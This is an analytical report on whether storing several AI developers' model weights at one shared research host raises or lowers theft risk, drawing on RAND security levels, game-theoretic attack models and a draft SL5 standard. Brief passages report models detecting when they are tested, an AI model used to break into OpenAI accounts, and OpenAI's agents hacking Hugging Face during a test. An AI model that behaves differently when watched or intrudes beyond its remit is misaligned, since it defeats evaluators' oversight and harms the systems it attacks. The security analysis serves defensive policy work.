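# Pooling several AI developers' model weights in one facility: does it raise or lower the risk of theft?

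## What a shared host would hold, and who would try to steal it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their most capable AI models but keep the models themselves private. Outside researchers who want to test those models for dangerous abilities, or work out how they function, mostly have to use the same chat window or programming interface (API) as customers. One proposed remedy is a shared host, a single facility run by a party other than the developers, which would hold copies of several companies' models and let approved researchers experiment on them there. The main worry is theft, because a building that holds five companies' models is a better target than a building that holds one. But five companies can pay for better security together than any of them would pay for alone, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

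### Weights, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A trained AI model is mostly a long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model performs well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a security professor, who compares a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home. The first kind of company makes closed models, keeping the weights on computers it owns or rents and answering users' requests. The second kind makes open-weight models, which anyone can download.

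Training a model costs far more than running it, which gives thieves a reason to steal the weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids paying for the data, research and training, and needs only some computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

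After a theft, the developer can't control how the stolen copy is used. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, cut off accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes these controls and points out that a developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove the safety training, connect the model to other tools and pass it on, all without the developer knowing. The paper is about deliberate publication, but the developer loses the same controls when weights are stolen. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released. People used it to produce child sexual abuse material, and so many copies were in circulation that the company had no practical way to undo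 the damage.

### What an API does not let researchers do

Evaluators sort access to a model into three rough grades. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can see everything, including the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Most outside evaluations today are black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues.

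Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that deeper access to a model reduces false negatives, the cases where a model has a dangerous ability and the tests miss it. An evaluator who can see activations can attack the model's safeguards more effectively than one who can only send it prompts. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, noted that models now more often tell a test from real use. If a model may behave differently when it detects a test, its answers alone are weak evidence, and there is more reason to examine its internals. Some research in interpretability (the study of how a model's inner computations produce its behaviour) requires direct access to the parameters, according to *Frontier Open-Weight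 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

Regulation adds some pressure in the same direction. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to internal components where appropriate (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*), though nobody has settled what "sufficient" means.

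Each deeper level of access also gives a thief more to work with. A model's word probabilities can reveal its size and internal dimensions, and full white-box access, if a developer grants it carelessly, amounts to handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think safeguards can manage the risk. The most important safeguard here is structured access, in which researchers work on the model's internals through a controlled interface without ever taking possession of the model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 paper by Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, examines what such an interface would need to provide.

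### The host

A working version exists, though only for models whose weights are already public. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, using money from the US National Science Foundation. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on its own machines. The program might run a prompt through a large model, overwrite the output of one component at a chosen layer with the researcher's own numbers, and record the effect on another component. NDIF then sends back the measurements, so the researcher never holds the weights.

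Bau's memo proposes extending this to closed models. Companies would place their weights with providers that have no stake in the competition between them and that have technical defences against copying. One defence is to cap how much data leaves the host, which is practical because frontier models take up terabytes while the results of an experiment are usually small. Bau reckons that smuggling out a very large model through the research interface would then use up all users' combined bandwidth for many months or years, and that a watchful host would notice. This seems right for dishonest researchers, but the cap protects less against an insider at the host, or an outsider with an administrator's password, who might be able to lift it.

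Bau describes a network of several providers, but the argument about theft arises from a more concentrated version, in which several developers (the depositors) each leave a copy of their weights with the same host in the same place. We can't learn from NDIF how that would go, because the service hosts the largest open models, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, and anyone can already download those.

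### Five kinds of attacker

The security a shared host needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights. These range from guessing passwords to military takeover, and include bribing staff and planting a job candidate. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each.

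| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyists, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
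| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

The least capable attackers run a downloaded script against a thousand companies and steal whatever they can reach. The most capable are intelligence services that assign a team to one company, study its software and suppliers, and build tools for that target alone. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

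RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed sharply about the upper half of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority. This disagreement makes it harder to decide whether to put several companies' weights in one facility. The experts did agree that insiders are a major risk and deserve a major effort to counter.

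### The record so far

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the leading models of its day leaked irreversibly. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Within weeks the full model, including its weights, was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

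According to the public accounts, both models leaked through outside parties that had received copies, not through a break-in at the developer. This is a decent argument for hosting models rather than distributing them, because a distributed model is only as safe as its most careless recipient, and a host that keeps the weights in its own building closes off that route. But two leaks are limited evidence, and they have no bearing on whether five developers should share one host or run five.

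Other thefts have taken material related to the weights rather than the weights themselves. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about GPT-4. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers from OpenAI's, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues count that as model theft. But distillation produces an imitation, and an attacker can do it through an ordinary customer account, so a shared host has little effect on it.

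None of these accounts describes the theft of a closed flagship model's weights from the company that made it, but such a theft could have gone unreported or undetected. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a victim may see no sign of the theft.

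### The threat in late 2026

Attackers do not always come over the network. On 9 October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid a recorder behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research and dealings with government. OpenAI staff found it about two days after he allegedly planted it. These claims come from a criminal complaint, and no court has tested them. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he took model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. If the allegation is true, he is an insider in at least RAND's third class, and in a higher one if a state backed him, which the Justice Department's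 announcement does not allege.

In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI described years of internal warnings about lax security. Most of the company's code sat in one repository, and anyone with access to it could read the details of projects far from their own work. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, explained the neglect by saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says the repository does not contain the weights, its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict controls, and it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August.

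Bengio and colleagues reported in February that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI systems to assist in real cyberattacks. Since then, the targets have included AI companies. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there into some internal systems, including the code repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing what they found. That summer, OpenAI's own agents hacked into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test. In late October, another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had broken into Anthropic and reached internal channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

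As far as is known, nobody took weights in any of these episodes. But three people at a small firm used a commercial AI model to get into one of the most targeted companies in the world. RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 on the assumption that skill and staff are scarce. If AI makes them less scarce, a crime syndicate may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND thought only a state agency could manage, and a host built to SL3 would be less secure than its rating implies.

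### One prize, or one fortress

The first argument against pooling is that a shared host adds another copy of the weights to protect. Developers still need their own copies to serve customers and build the next version, and the deposited copy would be guarded by staff they did not hire. RAND describes top-priority state operations as rare even for the most advanced states, because each needs a team that tailors its work to the target. An intelligence service that can mount only a handful will presumably aim one at the site where a single success yields five companies' models. Stealing from five separate sites would require five campaigns, and the first theft might alert the other four victims. At a shared host, a common fault (one flaw, stolen key or mistake that exposes every depositor at once) leads directly to total loss, the theft of everybody's weights in one break-in, and no one can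 recall the weights afterwards. The host also exists to run outsiders' code on the models' internals, while RAND's main advice at SL3 is to cut such exposure aggressively.

The case for pooling starts with the fact that researchers will want access even if nobody builds a shared host. Companies will hand out copies, as Meta did, or each will build its own system for deep access, with its own mistakes, under managers who worry more about rivals than about spies. RAND's upper security levels are expensive and require rare skills. SL4 calls for a security team that has faced state attackers and can find unknown software flaws. There are probably too few such people for every developer, but one site might be able to hire them. Unlike developers, a research host also doesn't need to serve the public. RAND notes that keeping commercial models online limits how far a company can isolate them. A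 facility with a few hundred users can tightly restrict outgoing data, make people wait for their results, and shut down for a week when something looks wrong. If precautions like these raise the host's security from a level that a criminal gang could defeat to one that only a state's best operation could, the host may attract more attackers than any developer does and still lose its weights less often.

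## How to compare one shared target with several separate ones

Developers keep their own copies of the weights, so a thief who can't get into a shared host can still try the developers. If five companies share a host, there are six targets, so comparing one well-guarded host with five badly guarded companies is misleading. If theft were the only concern, the safest choice would be to give outside researchers no deep access.

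A fair comparison sets the shared facility against other ways of giving researchers that access. Each developer could place its weights with a separate outside host, which makes ten sites in all. Or researchers could travel to each developer and work on its machines, which adds no sites but brings more people near the existing copies of the weights.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose five developers each have a 4% chance of having their weights stolen from their own premises in a given year. An outside host has a 2% chance whether it is separate or shared, so pooling doesn't change how secure the host is. Each break-in is independent of the others.

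A developer with one copy at home and one at an outside host avoids theft only if neither site is breached. The chance of that is 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9408, which leaves a 5.92% chance of theft per year. Across five developers, the expected number robbed is 0.296 per year. This number is the same whether they use five separate hosts or share one, because each developer faces the same two risks either way.

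Sharing a host lowers the chance that thieves rob at least one developer. With separate hosts, there are ten sites to break into, and the chance that thieves get into at least one is 1 − (0.96⁵ × 0.98⁵), or 26.3%. With a shared host, there are only six sites, and the chance falls to 1 − (0.96⁵ × 0.98), or 20.1%. But thieves who get into the shared host take all five developers' weights, so there is a 2% chance of total loss. With separate hosts, no single break-in can cause that, and the chance that thieves rob all five developers separately in the same year is below one in a million.

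| Arrangement (invented figures) | Expected thefts per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | 0.200 | 18.5% | none |
| Researchers visit each developer, raising its risk from 4% to 5% | 0.250 | 22.6% | none |
| Five separate outside hosts at 2% | 0.296 | 26.3% | none |
| One shared host at 2% | 0.296 | 20.1% | 2% |

 

Visits look good in this table only because the assumed 5% is low. If visitors raised each developer's own risk to 5.92%, expected thefts would be 0.296 and the chance of at least one would be 26.3%, both the same as with five separate hosts.

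A shared host can be easier to breach than each separate host and still have a lower chance of at least one theft. Counting outside hosts alone, if five separate hosts each have a 2% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). The shared host is therefore better on this measure if its breach probability is below 9.6%. To do no worse on expected thefts, its breach probability must be 2% or lower. Home copies add the same risk to both arrangements, so they don't change either threshold. The shared host has a higher risk of total loss at any realistic breach probability.

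Treating the separate hosts as independent is a generous assumption, because five hosts that buy the same software also share its flaws. If half of each host's 2% risk of a break-in came from a flaw that opened all five at once, the chance of at least one break-in would fall from 9.6% to about 5.9%, and the chance of losing all five models through that flaw would be 1%. The shared host's risk of total loss would then look less unusual, and its advantage in the chance of at least one break-in would shrink.

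### When attackers respond

The comparison so far assumes that break-ins happen at a fixed rate, like accidents. But thieves can choose their targets based on what a site holds and how well it is guarded. A simple model sets the breach probability at A / (A + D), where A is the effort attackers put into a site over a year and D is the effort its defenders put in. Equal effort gives a breach probability of 50%. Such formulas are called contest success functions, and Hausken (2007) uses one to study systems under attack.

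If five separate hosts each have a defence of 10 and face an attack effort of 1, thieves have a 1/11, or 9.1%, chance of getting into each one in a year. A single host with all the defence and all the attack effort has a defence of 50 and faces an attack effort of 5, so the chance is 5/55, again 9.1%. Expected thefts stay at 0.45 a year, because a break-in at the shared host counts as five thefts, but the chance of at least one theft falls from 37.9% to 9.1%. Pooling the defence therefore does not reduce expected thefts if the attackers pool their effort as well.

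| At the shared host (invented figures) | Attack effort | Defence | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers put in only what one separate host faced | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| Both sides pool everything | 5 | 50 | 9.1% |
| The larger prize doubles the attack effort | 10 | 50 | 16.7% |
| Depositors halve their contributions | 5 | 25 | 16.7% |
| Both of these happen | 10 | 25 | 28.6% |

Even in the last row, the shared host's chance of a theft is lower than the 37.9% chance of at least one theft across five separate hosts. With a defence of 50, attack effort would have to reach about 30, six times the original total, to cancel that advantage. But expected thefts rise above the separate hosts' 0.45 as soon as attack effort passes the original total of 5. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that concentration brings stronger and earlier attacks, and thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges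 provide some evidence for this.

Many versions of the formula also raise A and D to a power, called the contest intensity, which determines how strongly an advantage in effort affects the chance of success. Nobody can measure it well for model weights. With a power of 1, doubling the attack effort from 5 to 10 raises the breach probability from 9.1% to 16.7%. With a power of 2, the same doubling nearly quadruples the probability, from 1.0% to 3.8%. Splitting up the assets may itself change the intensity, and the model in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity* (Hausken and Levitin, 2008) allows for this.

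Assuming that the thief spreads his effort evenly over five hosts also understates the risk of defending separately. A thief who wants one particular developer's model can put all 5 units of effort into that developer's host, where the defence is 10, and will succeed a third of the time. Against a pooled defence of 50, he would need 25 units to do as well. Separate defences therefore help this thief as much as a budget five times larger would help him against a pooled one. This seems to me the best argument for pooling, and it depends on the attacker being able to choose his target while the defenders have to protect all of theirs.

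Game theorists have studied this problem for a century under the name Colonel Blotto. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys the standard game, in which two sides divide fixed budgets among several contests at the same moment, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. An opponent can exploit an allocation it can predict, so good play usually means randomising. A host can't randomise much, because it can't keep moving its walls and security staff between buildings. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) is closer to the situation here, because the defender commits first and the attacker then chooses a site. The defender's best plan in that game is a fixed allocation that makes the attacker's most attractive option as poor as possible.

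A developer's own premises may well be the most attractive target for a thief. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a model, later published under the same title (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), in which the attacker sees the defences and picks the site with the highest value multiplied by chance of success. In the worked example, a developer's site has a 4% breach probability and the shared host has 2%. If we read these as the chances that an attempt succeeds, a thief who wants one model does better at the developer's site. The host becomes the better target once its contents are worth more than twice as much to him as a single model. If five models are worth five times as much as one, the host must cut its breach probability to 0.8% to be no more attractive than a developer's site.

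Strengthening the host beyond that point sends attackers back to the developers. Bier found that a site can be "too secure", because extra protection there pushes attacks towards something the defender values more. For a depositor, money spent on the host is partly wasted if its own copy remains easier to steal. Bier's model allows only one attack, but a patient intelligence service could try the host and then the developers.

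A more valuable target can also attract attackers who would otherwise have stayed away. In an extension of Bier's model, the attacker strikes only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the operation, including the value of whatever else the same people could have done. Suppose a state values each model at 100 and an operation costs it 20. If it has a 9.1% chance of breaching a separate host, its expected gain is 9.1, so it stays away. With the same chance of breaching a shared host that holds five models, its expected gain is 45.5, so it attacks. Deterring it again would require cutting the breach probability to 4%, which takes a defence of 120 against an attack effort of 5.

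Defending the host well may make it an even more valuable target. Bier cites work by Keohane and Zeckhauser on how government protection makes a city safer, which draws more people there and makes it a better target. Under certain conditions, the residents end up as badly off as before. Bier thinks the assumptions may be unrealistic, but that a weaker version of the effect could still reduce the benefit of protection. A host with a good security record would presumably attract more developers and more capable models, so a breach probability that was acceptable for five models might not be acceptable for twelve.

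### Whether depositors would pay

The calculations above gave the shared host a defence of 50 because five developers would each have spent 10 alone. They might not spend as much when they share a host.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar. For two broad families of formulas linking spending to the chance of a breach, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect with no extra spending. They left open whether this limit holds more widely, and Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) reported that Jan Willemson had challenged it.

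With attack effort held fixed, the contest formula belongs to the first of Gordon and Loeb's families. Suppose a developer would lose 121 units if thieves took its outside copy, and the host faces an attack effort of 1. The developer wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending on defence, 121/(1 + D) + D. The best level of spending is D = 10, the defence assumed earlier, which is about 8% of the possible loss.

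The 37% ceiling is a poor guide to a shared host's budget, though. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed and exclude catastrophic losses. They also say they haven't modelled the case where one investment protects several sets of information with correlated risks, as a shared host's would. And the firm in their model counts only its own losses. If a criminal uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, the calculation excludes the hospital's loss, so even a developer that spends the model's optimal amount may spend too little to protect everyone else.

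Gordon and Loeb's model helps explain why pooling might be worthwhile. It normally assumes that a firm can buy security in small amounts, but they note that the firm will buy none if there is a large enough fixed cost. Much of what RAND calls for at its upper levels can't be bought in small amounts, such as an isolated network or a team that has faced state attackers. Suppose one of these costs 30 units however many models it protects, and cuts the breach probability from 9.1% to 1%. The improvement is worth about 10 units to one developer with 121 at stake, which is too little to justify the cost, but about 49 to five such developers together, which is enough.

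Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three ways that individual efforts can combine to determine a system's security. Under total effort, security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when citizens build one wall around a city. Under weakest link, it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point. Under best shot, it depends on the largest effort, as when there are several walls and attackers have to get over the highest.

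A shared budget is a case of what Varian calls "total effort", where protection depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Varian shows that voluntary contributions will fall short of what would be best for the group. The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything, and the others free-ride. If all the parties are identical, their combined contribution stays at the level one of them would choose alone, however many join.

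In the example, a manager who counted all five developers' losses (605 units) and faced an attack effort of 5 would choose a defence of 50. But a developer that counts only its own loss of 121 would stop contributing once total spending reached about 19.6. Thieves would then get into the shared host 20.3% of the time. That is lower than the 37.9% chance of at least one theft from five separate hosts, but expected thefts more than double, from 0.45 to 1.02. A shared host funded by voluntary contributions could easily be worse than separate ones, so it would need to charge fixed fees as a condition of entry.

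Varian also considers fines for failures. Under total effort, the fine should fall on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, and it should equal the others' losses. At a shared host, that would probably be the operator. But a research host probably couldn't pay for five companies' lost models, and raising a fine far beyond what the operator can pay adds little to its incentive.

If each depositor has an administrator's account for updating its own model, and a thief with one such account can reach the other models, the host becomes a weakest-link system. Its security then depends on the depositor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Varian finds that when costs vary between parties, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A sixth depositor will therefore usually improve security by contributing to the guards' wages, but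 also weaken it by adding another way in. Good tenant isolation limits that harm.

Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* are somewhat reassuring. They strongly supported the prediction that people free-ride least in weakest-link situations and most in best-shot ones. A depositor who knows that its own carelessness can expose everyone's weights has a reason to take care. But this doesn't help if the depositor is careless because it has little to lose.

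Bier finds that separate hosts, by contrast, together spend more on security than is worthwhile. Each improvement at one site makes the others more likely targets, so their owners spend more in response, creating a "security race." A central decision-maker spends less and is better off overall, even though attacks succeed more often. This lower spending is efficient only if the defenders bear all the losses. If stolen weights also endanger the public, some of the extra spending in the race may be worthwhile.

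A central decision-maker could also set security standards for five separate hosts and divide a common budget between them, without keeping everything in one building. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes a case in which the defender can spend on intelligence or border defence, which protect every site at once. The equivalent here might be a team that tracks state hackers and warns all five hosts, or one that looks for flaws in the software they share. Developers could pool this part of the defence while keeping their weights apart, but they couldn't share a guard at the door or an isolated network in the same way.

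*Protection vs. separation in parallel non-homogeneous systems* (Hausken and Levitin, 2009) analyses when a defender should split up assets and when it should protect them together. With unlimited resources and the same unit costs of protection and attack for every asset, splitting isn't worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if it makes enough of the assets cheaper to defend, or if there are many assets of the same type. Splitting up model weights probably makes defence more expensive, since each site needs its own night shift, and that favours a shared facility. But the paper's analysis covers systems whose parts each contribute to performance, where an attack reduces what the system can do. Theft of weights differs because the owner's copy still works, and the damage depends on what the thief can do with the stolen copy.

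### What a second stolen model is worth

Five models are worth five times as much to a thief as one only if the thief values the fifth as much as the first, which is doubtful for many thieves. For example, a criminal who wants a model that will write malicious software without refusing needs only one capable model, and a second of similar ability adds little.

A rival developer has more use for the full set, because comparing several models could show it which design choices the leading companies share and let it copy the best of each. A state might want every model so that it can search each one, at its own pace, for inputs that defeat the company's safeguards, then use those inputs against the company's customers. One developer's weights may be only a partial guide to another's weaknesses, so the fifth model could be worth nearly as much as the first. These motives are guesses, because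 there is no public case of a thief taking closed weights from several leading developers.

Varian's short treatment of attackers shows how much depends on whether a thief needs only one model or values them all. He compares the defender's cost of effort, divided by what the defender stands to lose, with the attacker's cost divided by what the attacker stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is higher, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Suppose the ratios at a separate host are 0.3 for the defender and 0.2 for the attacker, so the attacker keeps attacking. Pooling five models cuts the defender's ratio to 0.06, provided the depositors act as one. A thief who needs only one model still has a ratio of 0.2 and now gives up, but for a thief who values all five equally,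 the ratio falls to 0.04 and he still attacks.

Which measure of loss to use also depends on the value of the models stolen after the first. If the first theft does most of the damage, the right measure is the chance of at least one theft, and by that measure a shared host can be a good deal easier to rob than each separate developer and still be safer overall. If each theft does separate harm, the expected number of thefts matters more. The chance of losing every model deserves extra weight if the set is worth more than the sum of its parts, or if a government is counting on some of its country's developers to stay ahead of a rival after others have been robbed.

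Developers and the public may disagree even if they accept the same numbers. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its investment whether or not its competitors lose theirs, so for developers as a group the losses add up. Someone who mainly fears a criminal with an unrestricted model cares most about the first theft. If a shared host has a 5% chance of being breached and five separate hosts have a 2% chance each, that person should prefer the shared host, because the chance of at least one breach among the five is 9.6%, but each developer should prefer its own host, because 2% is lower than 5%.

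## What studies of weight security say about gathering copies in fewer places

The case for a shared host depends on one well-funded site being much harder to steal from than several ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is true for model weights. There is expert advice, but most of it was written for a single company guarding its own models. Some of it favors keeping one company's copies in fewer places, which is different from storing several companies' weights together.

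### Fewer copies, for one company

From security level 2 (SL2) upwards, RAND advises companies to gather the copies of their weights on a limited number of systems. At SL1, a company only has to encrypt its weights, restrict access and log who opens them. At SL2, it must keep them only on servers. Researchers can still make copies that nobody tracks, for example by moving a model to another server to run an experiment. But every copy has to meet the same security rules, and the company must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. RAND calls centralising the copies a prerequisite for many other controls, presumably because a security team can't restrict or monitor a copy it doesn't know about.

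At SL3 the company keeps its weights in a few centrally managed locations. It can still have several copies, such as one for training, one for research and one for serving customers, but several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy. The machines that hold weights can't run less secure software, and no other organisation may use them.

At SL4, each copy sits in a "protected setup", which is physically separate from everything else and has a few tightly defined connections to the outside. A setup can be a single machine or a whole data centre, and a company can have more than one. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet this requirement, and says any cloud arrangement must at least give the company's hardware its own room.

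| Level | Where copies may sit | Who may reach them | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Servers only; untracked copies must meet the same rules | Relevant staff, including the whole development team | Internal network, hardware security keys, a log of every interaction |
| SL3 | A few central locations, on machines no other organisation uses | At most 100 people running their own code under an output limit, 50 working directly on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies | Software that makes copying difficult |
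| SL4 | Physically separate setups | Staff who pass a stricter reliability programme, and never third parties | Special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, except for copies in commercial use | Staff under supervision | Very few outside connections |

From SL3 upwards, even authorised researchers can't read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. RAND suggests three ways to work under this rule. Researchers can call only functions that the security team has certified, such as one that returns the output of the model's final layer for a given input. They can run any code on a server that limits how much data leaves. Or they can work in a room with an isolated network and no electronic devices, where they can do anything to the weights but take away only what they can remember or write down.

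Certifying functions is difficult because even a function that returns one weight at a time can expose the whole model if an engineer calls it repeatedly. RAND also notes that popular interpretability software fails all three tests because it gives its user full access to the weights. A shared host would have to rebuild those tools before it could claim SL3.

SL4 is worse for outside researchers. Its hardware interface accepts simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it further. An interpretability researcher who wants to overwrite one component's output partway through a computation would probably have to work inside the protected setup, where third parties aren't allowed. Taken literally, the rules would prevent outside researchers from doing this work.

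All of this advice is for one organisation managing its own copies. A company that goes from forty scattered copies to three has fewer to guard, but depositing another with a shared host brings the total to four. The host and the researchers who use it are third parties. On a plain reading, then, RAND's advice counts against depositing weights with any outside host.

I don't think that reading settles the matter. RAND offers its levels as a starting point for companies to adapt, and its list of settings that need protection includes one where a separate organisation runs the model. It also says that any supplier who could access sensitive material must match the company's own security. A developer could treat a host as such a supplier and require it to match the developer's own level because, as RAND points out, thieves can still steal a well-defended company's weights if a less secure copy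 exists.

A shared host would also have to decide whether the limits on people apply to each model or to the whole building. Five separate hosts could admit 100 researchers each, for a total of up to 500, though the real number would be lower because many researchers would want to compare models and so appear on several lists. A shared host that admitted only 100 people would have to turn most of them away. If it admitted 100 per model, up to 500 people would use one facility, and a failure of tenant isolation could expose every model to all of them. The limit of 20 people who can make copies raises the same problem, because if the host's own 20 administrators handle every model, each of them could take all five.

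RAND's experts disagreed about these limits even for a single company. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought this cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### What the top level would take

In 2024, RAND judged Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is now trying to make it possible. The task force's own description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, says that current best practice falls short and that, on the present path, AI companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

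The task force's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. It adapts 43 controls, in ten families, from the catalogue that US government agencies use. It covers only measures that need years of planning, so a full standard would be longer. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the draft doesn't claim that they endorse all of it.

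The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and whatever access their state has built up over decades. No research host will match that spending, so a host would need defences that attackers can't easily overcome by spending more.

The main defence is to isolate the whole network from the internet and other outside networks. Within it are "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas containing only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit inside one facility. A company can have enclaves in several places, but it can't connect them directly by network, and large transfers must travel on encrypted drives. Hardware at the boundary also caps outgoing data, and the cap is meant to hold even if an attacker gets past every other defence.

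For the building, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the rules US intelligence agencies follow for rooms where people handle secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally with no windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that electronics give off, which a skilled attacker can use to reconstruct data. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. When an alarm goes off, guards must respond within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within fifteen if it is locked away.

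The chips are harder to get than the building. The draft calls for AI chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and block access from the computer they are plugged into, even if an attacker controls it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to stop someone with physical access. Manufacturers have to build in such features before production starts, so buyers need to request them years ahead. A research host that buys a few hundred chips will have little influence over Nvidia and would probably have to wait for whatever features the large developers can persuade manufacturers to build.

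Staff fall into five tiers by what they can access. People in the top tier are interviewed, as are their references. They face new checks every 13 months, close monitoring at work and restrictions after they leave. Only they may enter the secured areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting may not be enough for this level of threat, in which case a government would have to help.

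The task force aims to have the groundwork ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has proposed a two-to-three-year government effort, led by the White House, to keep SL5 achievable. The task force's dates suggest that a host that started planning today could offer SL5 in 2028 at the earliest, assuming the chips arrive on time.

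The draft is written for a company that is automating its own research, and some of its rules would be very awkward for visiting academics. Interpretability work needs the weights, so it has to happen inside an enclave, where Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding. A researcher using the National Deep Inference Fabric today can run an experiment, change a line of code and run it again. In an enclave, someone would have to test and sign the new version first. The researcher also couldn't connect from a laptop at home, because any device with network access to protected material must be inside a secured area.

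A host might avoid some of this by approving basic operations in advance and letting researchers combine them. But according to the draft, an attacker can chain individually harmless operations to extract data, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

These rules apply only to models a company judges dangerous enough to need them, so a host could hold older models under lighter protection. Thieves would gain less from stealing the older models, but researchers would also learn less from them about the newest systems.

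### Several tenants in one building

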